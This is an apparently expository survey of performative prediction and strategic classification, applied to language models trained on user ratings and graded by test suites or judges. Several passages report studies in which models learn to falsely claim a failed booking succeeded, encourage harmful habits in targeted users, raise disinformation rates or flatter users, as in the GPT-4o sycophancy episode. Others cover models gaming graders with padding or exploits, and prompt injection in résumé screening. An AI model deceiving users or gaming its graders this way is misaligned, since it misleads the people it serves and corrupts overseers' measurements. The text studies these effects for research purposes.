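This approach suits a judge better than the model it grades. A judge that learns to predict human ratings can use squared error. But if a model that writes answers gives answer a with probability p(a), its average loss is the sum of p(a) × loss(a), which is linear in the probabilities, as in the answer-length example. An exact refit therefore puts all the probability on whichever answer scores best, even if its lead is tiny, unless the developers add a penalty that restores the curvature.

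### Settings made of text

Prompts and memories raise a more basic problem because they don't vary continuously. Curvature describes how the loss changes between one setting and another, but no prompt lies halfway between an instruction to cite a source and an instruction to justify a figure. Sensitivity can still be defined by choosing a distance between prompts, such as the number of words changed. But ε would be very large, because deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Adding one sentence can have as large an effect, as it did in the benchmarks Zeng and colleagues examined.

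The theorem that guarantees a stable point under weaker conditions doesn't apply either, because it also requires a continuous range of settings. With only two prompts, each may score better than the other on the data the other produces, and then neither is stable.

The loop can't drift forever if prompts have a length limit and each version depends only on the one before it. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so the loop must eventually return to one it has already used, and from there it either stays put or repeats a cycle. But the number of possible prompts is so large that this may never matter in practice.

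### Reactions that depend on history

Users remember bad answers from earlier versions. Engineers who add a test after an incident usually keep it even after replacing the model that caused the incident. Rolling back to last month's prompt may not bring back last month's data. Earlier versions can also affect later results within one conversation, as with the essay judge whose scores changed when it could see earlier drafts.

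In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the deployed model. In their example, the outcome is yₜ = 1 + εyₜ₋₁ + εθₜ, and the best fit sets the model's prediction θₜ equal to the last outcome, so yₜ = 1 + 2εyₜ₋₁. The dependence on past data doubles the feedback, so refitting converges only if ε is below ½ instead of 1. With ε = 0.6, the outcome would settle at 2.5 without this dependence, but with it each change in the outcome is 1.2 times as large as the last. Their general condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is stricter than the original.

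If the data depend strongly enough on their own past, they can alternate between two distributions while the developer keeps redeploying the same model. Brown and colleagues call this thrashing. The data can also shift under an unchanged model because some people react slowly. In another example from Brown and colleagues, one group responds to the current version, a second to the previous one, and so on. Refitting then converges under the original limit on ε, but more slowly. In a loan simulation with three such groups, accuracy levelled off long before the classifier stopped changing, except when the groups reacted very strongly.

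Slow reactions can also steady a loop. Suppose that each time the model raises a setting by one unit, the best-scoring value of that setting falls by 1.5. If all of the data catches up with the new version each round, each change reverses the last and is 1.5 times as large. If only half of the data catches up, the multiplier becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, and the loop quickly settles.

*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray et al., 2022) studies this kind of gradual catching up and gives algorithms that reach the performative optimum if the long-run risk is itself strongly convex. In experiments based on a pilot of variable parking prices, planning for the delayed reaction lowered expected costs for both drivers and the institution setting the prices. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai,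 2021) models people with memory as a random process that approaches D(θ) only if θ stays fixed.

In all these settings, a test soon after release can mislead because the data are still adjusting to the model. If a quarter of the remaining adjustment happens each week, about 10% of the total is still to come after eight weeks. The relevant measure is the loss once the data have finished adjusting to a model that stays in place, which Kehrenberg and colleagues call the long-term performative risk.

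Operators will rarely know whether their loop meets any of these conditions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether people react according to a fixed rule, let alone measure how sensitive that rule is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional on the reactions not being too sensitive.

### Reactions that are too strong

The last row of the table produces drift instead of a cycle. Suppose users judge a model's enthusiasm against what they have come to expect, so that the best-scoring level is 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, refitting gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists. With ε = 1.5, it gives 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1. There is a stable point at −2, but every refit moves the model further from it. A real model would eventually hit a limit, such as the maximum length of an answer.

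Averaging old data with new extends the range in which refitting works, but not by much. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, measured reactions through predictions, as Mofakhami and colleagues did. Refitting to the average of the last two rounds raised the limit on feedback strength from 1 to about 1.155. They also proved that, under the original theorem's conditions, combining past datasets can at most halve the worst-case fraction of the distance to the stable point that remains after each round. In a credit-scoring simulation, using data from two rounds instead of one nearly halved the jump in loss after each deployment, and longer histories brought smaller further gains.

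Averaging two rounds doesn't cure the audit example, where the reaction is a jump. The gaming rate ends up repeating 0%, 50%, 50%.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, asked whether another method could find a stable point when repeated refitting does not. With one setting, it often can. In the enthusiasm example with ε = 1.5, the first movement is 1 and each later one is 1.5 times the last, so the formula from the coin example gives the stable point, 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2. With many interacting settings, the problem can become intractable once εβ/γ, which they call ρ, is even slightly above 1, because finding even an approximately stable point is then PPAD-complete.

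PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take extremely long. A typical problem is to find where a road ends in an enormous network of one-way roads, given its start. Every junction has at most one road in and one road out, so the road must end somewhere, but it may pass through exponentially many junctions first, and no known shortcut works for every network. This problem is complete, meaning it is among the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is also complete.

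The difficulty appears even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with θ. When the answer must be stable to within a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for values of ρ even closer to 1, so refitting can fail in a narrow band above the threshold where other methods succeed.

A separate result shows that, for any method that learns about the reaction only by deploying a model and seeing what the refit would be, the number of refits needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of settings. This result doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about computation. If the number doubled with each added setting, 40 settings would take about a trillion refits. A company that ships a new version every five hours completes about 1,750 a year.

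The hard cases are constructed so that each refit returns mostly the settings the developer just deployed, plus a small contribution from an arbitrary mathematical puzzle. The loop is stable only at settings that solve the puzzle, so a general method for stabilising loops would also have to solve every such puzzle.

Earlier work showed that finding the best rule for strategic classification is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A developer could settle for a rule whose accuracy, after applicants react, can't be improved by changing any single case's label, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding one is hard too. Such a rule always exists, because a series of changes that each raise accuracy must eventually end, but finding it is as hard as other local search problems that can require exponentially many steps.

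Anagnostides and colleagues also consider a developer who controls how hard it is for applicants to adapt, for example through audits. Finding a stable point is then PPAD-hard. They suspect that it may be easier when the developer lacks this control, but that question is still open.

These results concern the worst case among all loops that meet the stated conditions, including ones mathematicians built to be difficult, so they don't show that any particular deployment is difficult. Perdomo and colleagues' loan simulation settled at several reaction strengths beyond the theorem's limit. A problem can also be easy to solve even when the loop cycles, since anyone could find the stable answer length by trying medium-length answers.

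The results show that no retraining procedure can guarantee a single stable version within a practical number of releases for every loop above the threshold, so a developer who expects a loop to settle needs evidence about that particular loop. Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures avoid this limit only because they don't have to produce a single version.

### What the pattern of versions can reveal

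The evaluator or users may or may not be reacting to a loop that oscillates. In the experiment with swapped test answers, GPT-5 alternated between better and worse programs even though the tests never changed. Noisy scores can also make a loop alternate between two equally good prompts. To distinguish a reacting environment from noise, an operator can save the tasks and scoring rules from both phases and run both versions on each set. If each version reliably wins on the data that the other produced, the environment is probably reacting. If neither wins reliably, noise is the more likely cause. The size of the swings is a poor measure of how strongly the environment reacts, as the answer-length example shows.

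Drift is harder to interpret. A loop whose movements shrink by 10% each round will settle and one whose movements grow by 10% won't, but after three releases the movements would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 in the first case and 1, 1.1, 1.21 in the second, a difference that sampling error could easily hide. If the data drifts while the model stays the same, that suggests users are reacting slowly or something outside the loop has changed. The operator can check for either by leaving the model unchanged for longer.

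A loop whose updates have become small may still be far from a stable point. Under the theorem's conditions, a version's distance from the stable point can be as much as the size of the next update divided by 1 − ρ. If a refit changes θ by 0.01, that distance could be 0.1 when ρ is 0.9, and 1 when ρ is 0.99. A loop that keeps whatever scores better can also stop changing because a lucky score locks in a version. In the audit example with all past data, the gaming rate becomes almost constant at 50%, but the record of when audits were on still shows a reaction every month or two.

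## Users who change in response to the model

In the examples so far, people reacted to a model by changing their requests, their expectations or how often they checked its work. A model can also change what its users believe and approve of. Because the same users rate its later answers, the model can get better ratings either by suiting them better or by changing them.

### Learning and steering

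Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes learning and steering. Suppose a provider has deployed model φ and is considering replacing it with θ. The performative risk of θ is the sum of two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how badly θ fits people as they are now, and learning reduces it. The bracketed term is the change in loss once people have reacted to θ. Steering reduces the loss by making people easier to predict or satisfy. A writing assistant that adapts to a user's taste for short answers is learning. If it gets the user used to vague answers, it is steering, and its ratings can rise even though its answers are no better.

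In the example of the coin that responds to predictions, moving from the stable point to the performative optimum worsens the model's fit to the current flips, which adds about 0.018 to the loss. But it also makes the coin more lopsided, which removes about 0.027. Ordinary refitting moves the coin as a side effect, while the optimum moves it further because doing so lowers the loss. Similarly, a model may get the best possible user ratings partly by changing its users, so an optimal model isn't necessarily safer.

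The optimum can steer less than the stable point. If the coin leaned away from predictions with the same strength (ε = −0.25), flips marked +1 would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, 66% at the stable point and 66.7% at the optimum. For a chatbot, which one steers more depends on whether its influence makes users easier or harder to satisfy. Teaching users to spot weak answers could make them harder to satisfy, so a provider that cared only about long-run ratings would have a reason not to teach them.

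### How far a provider can move its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change the people who use its service. For each action f the firm could take, they compare a user's current data, z(u), with the data the same user would produce after the action, z_f(u). Performative power is the largest average difference that any available action would cause:

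P = the maximum over f of the average over users of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here E is the average over random outcomes. Whoever applies the measure chooses the data and the distance, so P could describe a chatbot's power over how many hours people use it or over how strongly they believe a particular claim.

Performative power, P, measures how much individual users change, whereas the sensitivity ε measures how far the whole population's distribution moves per unit of change in θ. If a new version made trusting users sceptical and sceptical users trusting, the distribution might look the same, but P would be large.

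Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering users. If the firm fits its model to current data, its performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most P times a constant that depends on how quickly the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power can only learn from the data, much as a seller in a perfectly competitive market has to accept the going price.

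In their market model, a firm has the most power when it is a monopoly, and it gains power by personalising decisions for each user. Outside options reduce that power, and competition between just two firms with interchangeable services brings it to zero. Chatbots that remember their users probably have more power, because memory allows personalisation and makes a rival without that history a poorer substitute.

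The causal effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment on online search in which consistently ranking the first result lower diverted up to 66% of its clicks. They estimate that Google could influence about 30% of a shopping-comparison site's traffic, using assumed but realistic figures for where the site gets its visitors. An AI company could get a similar bound by giving a random group of users a different version of its model and tracking what they later ask, believe or do.

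### Models trained on simulated audiences

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that is now long out of date. In each round, Llama talked to users played by another language model, who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained Llama on those ratings.

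Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

In a therapy-like task, Williams and colleagues varied how many users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background text hinted that these users were gullible, but the researchers report that the result held without that hint. The model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at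 the expense of accuracy).

Most of this was the model learning users' preferences rather than steering them. The simulated users in the therapy task had fixed preferences, which the model learned through training, so this was a fixed-evaluator loop with different evaluators for different users. A third task came closer to steering. Users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and if the model persuaded them, the simulation gave them a good experience that could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. It shows that a model can learn to steer people when doing so raises its ratings, but it doesn't show how often steering would raise ratings from real users.

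In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personas chose between two versions. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's written comments. GPT-4o checked for harmful content in the text the models wrote for items not used in training.

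| Percentage of outputs flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

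Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known figure from the study, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. Some of the other changes are tiny. For example, Qwen's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches in a test set of 1,024 products.

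El and Zou interpret the pattern as a tradeoff in which models become more competitive but less honest. Qwen's sales results fit that interpretation poorly, because its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.5% of the time and still contained more misrepresentation. Fine-tuning may make a model less truthful regardless of what the audience prefers. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen pitches would separate this effect from that of training on the audience's preferences.

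The researchers also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers, but the test doesn't show that the false claims caused it. The simulated audience never changed during training, so in this experiment too, the model was learning weaknesses its audience already had.

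### Evidence from real users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude models to classify the conversations, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model.

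Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Rates varied greatly by topic, with at least moderate potential for one of the three problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge from the validation results, because over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

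In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings might therefore reinforce the problem. Topic could explain some of the difference, since people may rate a sympathetic chat about a relationship more generously than code that doesn't run. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, on different responses to the same prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes chose the response with more potential to disempower the user.

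Steering can also happen within a conversation, while the model's weights stay fixed. In most groups of conversations that could distort beliefs, the conversations became more extreme as they went on. Typically, a user suggested something doubtful, such as being under surveillance, and the model confirmed it. This prompted the user to make a larger claim, which became part of the context for the model's next answer. However, the researchers selected only conversations that were at least moderately serious, which favours ones that escalated, so the pattern may be less typical of conversations about doubtful claims in general.

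Other users withdraw from the model instead. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery, stopped conversing with it and kept it only for practical tasks. Their withdrawal can make the ratings misleading. Suppose 50 users like flattery, 50 dislike it, and half of those who dislike it leave. Approval of a flattering model then rises from 50% to 67% without anyone changing their mind, and the next round of training uses ratings from the people who stayed.

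Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about live feedback, arguing that people trying to get work done are hard to fool for long. Their coding model, Composer, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. In a test comparing versions on live users, the retrained model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

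Their argument is strongest where users can see whether the work succeeded, as programmers often can. It doesn't apply to a customer who can't see a booking error, and it may not apply to someone who wants to hear that a suspicion is true, since that person may never check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

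User feedback entered the loop during both training and testing. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training, then tried the finished update on a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage, but it released the update because the users seemed to like it.

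OpenAI's training also contributed. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

Other parts of the episode involved no retraining. Stored memories about a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they generally did. On April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This reduced much of the problem without changing the model's weights. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model.

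OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, says that it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Any brief test has this weakness when the environment changes in response to the model. Neither of OpenAI's two statements gives evidence that the update changed users' tastes, and the known failure was that the model learned too well from what people approve of in the moment.

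User ratings may also have amplified sycophancy that was already present. Researchers disagree about the stage of training at which it begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found it in models trained only to predict text, before any human feedback, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not replicate the finding.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in playful metaphors, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

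The investigators found that the goblin mentions clustered in one optional personality, called Nerdy, whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, a reward meant to encourage this personality had tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This preference appeared in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

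The main loop ran through OpenAI's own training. Rewarded answers contained creature words, the model used those words more often, and some of its outputs became examples for later fine-tuning. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Users' complaints about overfamiliar answers prompted the first investigation, but OpenAI did not trace the creature words to users' ratings.

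Changing the prompt had a large effect even with the weights fixed. After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction was not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

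The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, while the harmful advice in Williams and colleagues' experiment remained confined to 2% of users. The difference probably comes from how each behavior was rewarded elsewhere. The other 98% of simulated users rated harmful encouragement poorly, so training discouraged the model from giving it to them. An occasional goblin in an ordinary conversation barely reduced the model's reward, so training did not stop the habit from spreading.

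### Influence that people want

A general rule against influencing users would rule out teaching them or giving them good reasons to change their minds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction leads staff to arrange extra care, which may keep the patient out of hospital and so make the prediction wrong.

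Their review describes two attitudes to such effects, drawn from Khosrowi's work. Appraisal means accepting that influence can be good, while mitigation means trying to counteract it. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory because appraisal may let people's values shape a model until its predictions lose credibility, and mitigation may give up real benefits.

Performative power measures how much people change, not whether they are better off. A chatbot that corrects a false belief could have the same performative power as one that instils it.

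Sharma and colleagues offer a more useful starting point. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A change in behaviour is not disempowering by itself, and neither is losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available, or deciding to defer to someone else.

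Applying this definition requires information that a conversation rarely contains. Checking accuracy requires an outside source, and judging harm requires a baseline, such as what the person would have believed or done with a different assistant. Expressed regret provides some evidence, and the researchers found users who had sent messages written by Claude and later said the words weren't really theirs. But people who have fully accepted a false belief have no reason to regret it, so relying on regret would miss the most successful manipulation.

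Values are harder still, because the model may have changed them. If people judge the change by their new values, they may approve of it only because they were manipulated. But if they must judge it by their old values, they could never count as better off for being persuaded that they had been wrong about what matters. A workable definition would probably also have to consider how the change came about, for instance whether the person would still endorse it after learning what the model had left out and hearing the best case against it. To find out, someone other than the model would have to question users some time after the conversation.

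## The grader as classifier and the model as strategic applicant

People who apply for loans or school places adapt to the rules that decide who gets them. A model in a scoring loop is in a similar position, because the grader accepts or rejects its outputs and the model revises them until they pass. The simulated bank described earlier is based on strategic classification, the study of which rule works best once applicants have adapted to it.

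### The jury and the contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to predict which pupils will do well. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to succeed, so the number of books helps predict success until parents learn that the school uses it and buy books nobody reads.

Their model has two players, a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects every possible application. The contestant has true features x but can present different features y at a cost of c(x, y), which both players know. Scoring acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the contestant's best response is the presentation that gains the most after costs:

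Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

If the rule already accepts x, the contestant changes nothing. Otherwise the contestant makes the change that wins acceptance with the least effort, provided acceptance is worth that effort. The jury wants its decision about the version it sees, Δ(x), to match the correct decision about the original, x, so every change counts as gaming. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the jury commits to the rule that gives the most correct decisions after contestants make their best responses to it.

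For a language model, the rule is the test suite, rubric or judge. The true features x are the work the model would produce if it ignored the grader, and y is the version it submits.

### A pass mark that allows for faking

Suppose applicants' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only those at 0.6 or above deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each unit of faked quality subtracts 5 from that, so applicants will fake up to 0.2. A pass mark of 0.6 lets in everyone from 0.4 upwards, so 20% of all applicants pass without deserving to. A mark of 0.8 sorts everyone correctly, because only applicants at 0.6 or above can reach it by faking 0.2 or less.

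A mark of 0.75 admits everyone with a true quality of at least 0.55, including 5% of applicants who should not pass, yet refitting leaves the mark unchanged. Everyone with a true quality between 0.55 and 0.75 presents exactly 0.75, and three quarters of them deserve to pass. On these data, a slightly higher mark would reject the whole group and raise the error from 5% to 15%, and no lower mark would reduce it. The mark is therefore performatively stable, as is every mark from 0.7 to 0.8. A jury that starts at 0.6 and refits in steps of 0.01 stops at 0.70, where it still wrongly admits 10% of applicants.

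The table shows what happens as faking gets easier. The last column is the average amount that deserving applicants must spend to reach the mark.

| Cost of faking per unit | Most that anyone fakes | Best pass mark | Wrongly admitted | Cost to the deserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.25 |

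At a cost of 2 per unit, the correct pass mark would be 1.1, but the scale stops at 1. Everyone from 0.5 upwards presents perfect work, so no pass mark can separate those among them who deserve to pass from those who don't. Below a cost of 1.25, the jury would make fewer mistakes by rejecting everyone.

### When a jury can find the best rule

The best rule is easy to find in this example because the cost is separable, meaning that moving from presentation x to presentation y costs only the difference between a value assigned to each: c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the school example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. A contestant who can reach one presentation can reach any other with the same c₂, so the jury gains nothing by accepting one and rejecting the other. It only has to find the threshold of c₂ above which to accept every presentation.

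Hardt and colleagues prove that, for separable costs and with enough labelled examples, an efficient algorithm can get as close as the jury likes to the best possible accuracy. This holds even when the correct decisions follow a pattern that is hard to learn, because the contestants' changes blur its finer details. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a badly estimated cost function.

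The NP-hardness result mentioned earlier applies to general costs. Even finding a rule close to the best one is hard, including when the cost behaves like an ordinary distance and the jury knows the correct decision for every member of the population. In an intermediate case, contestants have several ways to fake, each with a separable cost, and choose the one with the lowest cost. The algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways to fake. A grader for a coding agent may have dozens of unrelated weaknesses, which puts it closer to the hard case of general costs.

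The jury in these results knows the applicants' cost function for faking. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, drop that assumption and let the jury see only the features applicants choose to present. For linear rules and a broad family of cost functions, their jury still does almost as well over many rounds as the best fixed rule would have done.

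If the grader is a neural network, even computing the applicant's best response is usually intractable. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, approximate it with gradient methods. They also note that a common shortcut, alternating between computing the responses and refitting the classifier, moves towards a Nash equilibrium instead of a Stackelberg one. The pass mark of 0.75 is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The jury does better at 0.8 only because the applicants change their behaviour in response.

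### What faking costs a language model

A language model has no money to spend, so its cost of faking must take another form, possibly the number of attempts. An exploit that turns up in a fraction p of attempts takes 1/p attempts to find on average, or 200 for the nearly worthless output that received a perfect score in Wahi's example. But the operator usually pays for those attempts. The model loses nothing by using every round up to its limit of, say, twenty, and it cannot go past that limit. Tokens are a cost to the model only if the score includes them, as in Gao and colleagues' router experiment.

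The risk of rejection can also deter faking. Suppose passing is worth 1, and an audit catches faked work with probability r and imposes a penalty L. Faking is then worthwhile only while 1 − r is greater than r × L. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed nine times the value of passing to deter faking. Cheaper computing doesn't change r or L, although a more capable model might reduce r by hiding its exploits better.

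As search gets easier, the model can reach more alternative versions of each answer. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows how this affects a jury that learns from its mistakes. Without gaming, a jury can find a perfect rule among 1,000 candidates after about ten mistakes by discarding at least half of the remaining rules each time. If applicants can each reach up to 1,000 other presentations, an unlucky sequence of applicants can force a jury that doesn't randomise to make at least 999 mistakes. If a model can reword an answer in millions of ways, the worst case is far more mistakes than a grader could learn from.

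The benefit of gaming can also fall as more applicants do it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text to résumés without adding any qualifications. The text reliably raised a candidate's rank when the candidates were similar and few others used it, but the advantage collapsed once most did. The same should happen when a system picks the best of several drafts, because padding that appears in every draft can't affect which one wins. If drafts only have to reach a fixed pass mark, padding can still help, because every padded draft can pass.

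Honest work gets easier along with faking, so their relative difficulty matters more than the difficulty of either alone. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, note that people typically act dishonestly when doing so is easier than genuine effort, and that earlier work found no way to prevent this through the design of a single classifier. They instead study a series of increasingly difficult and rewarding levels, each with a classifier that can decline to decide when it isn't confident.

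### Improvement and gaming

Suppose applicants in the pass-mark example could raise their true quality with the same effort it takes to fake it. With a mark of 0.6, everyone from 0.4 upwards would then have a true quality of at least 0.6, so the jury would make no mistakes and 60% of applicants would deserve to pass instead of 40%. Raising the mark to 0.8 would do harm, because applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 would give up. Yet the jury sees the same scores whether applicants improve or fake, with a fifth of them bunched at the mark, so it can't tell from the scores alone whether the mark should go up.

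Kleinberg and Raghavan studied how a rule can encourage improvement, and Miller, Milli and Hardt showed that designing such a rule requires learning which features are causal. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) builds on both. Changing a causal feature changes the outcome. For example, a higher income may make a borrower more likely to repay a loan. Education may be a spurious feature, which predicts repayment only because both depend on the borrower's background, so changing it would change only the prediction.

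Góis and colleagues prove that a rule using only causal features can avoid all mistakes under certain conditions, mainly that enough effort would turn any uncertain case into a success and that acceptance is worth this effort to applicants. The rule is deliberately too strict, so it rejects some people who would have succeeded anyway, and they improve until they pass. It also keeps working if applicants become willing to make more effort, whereas a rule that uses spurious features may then admit more people who have only gamed it.

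In the Costco example, the criterion that inputs should be "sourced or justified" rewards both improvement and gaming. If the grader opened the source and compared the figures, the padded sentence would no longer help, and using the better figure would be the main way to pass. Qualities such as insight or clarity are harder to check this way because nobody knows how to assess them separately from the writing that signals them.

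Even a feature that was once informative may stop being so. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that a rule changes people's features but not the relationship between features and outcomes. A citation often reflects real research when a writer adds it unprompted, but a rubric that rewards citations can violate this assumption by leading writers to add them without doing the research.

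### The burden on honest applicants

Stricter rules also affect applicants who deserve to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden of a rule as the average amount deserving applicants would have to spend to be accepted. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that when a jury becomes more accurate by accounting for gaming, this burden also rises.

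In the pass-mark example with a faking cost of 5, the burden is zero at a mark of 0.6, about 0.14 at 0.75 and 0.25 at 0.8. Half of the deserving applicants have to fake to reach 0.8. If the cost of faking falls from 5 to 2.5, the jury has to raise the mark to 1.0 to keep sorting everyone correctly, which doubles the burden.

The burden can fall unevenly. If faking costs one group 10 per unit instead of 5, its members can fake only 0.1, and a pass mark of 0.8 rejects a quarter of those members who deserve to pass. Milli and colleagues show that a more accurate jury can widen such gaps between groups. Góis and colleagues are more optimistic when the features are causal, because applicants who improve may benefit in the long run, for example by avoiding a loan they would have failed to repay.

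The mark of 0.8 works only if deserving applicants fake as readily as everyone else. Dong and colleagues consider this undesirable and assume that only applicants who should be rejected manipulate their features. Under that assumption, every mark from 0.6 to 0.8 gives the wrong result for 20% of applicants, because raising the mark by 0.05 rejects another 5% who don't deserve to pass and another 5% who do. Raising a grader's pass mark to offset padding therefore penalises a model that doesn't pad.

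### Which side moves first

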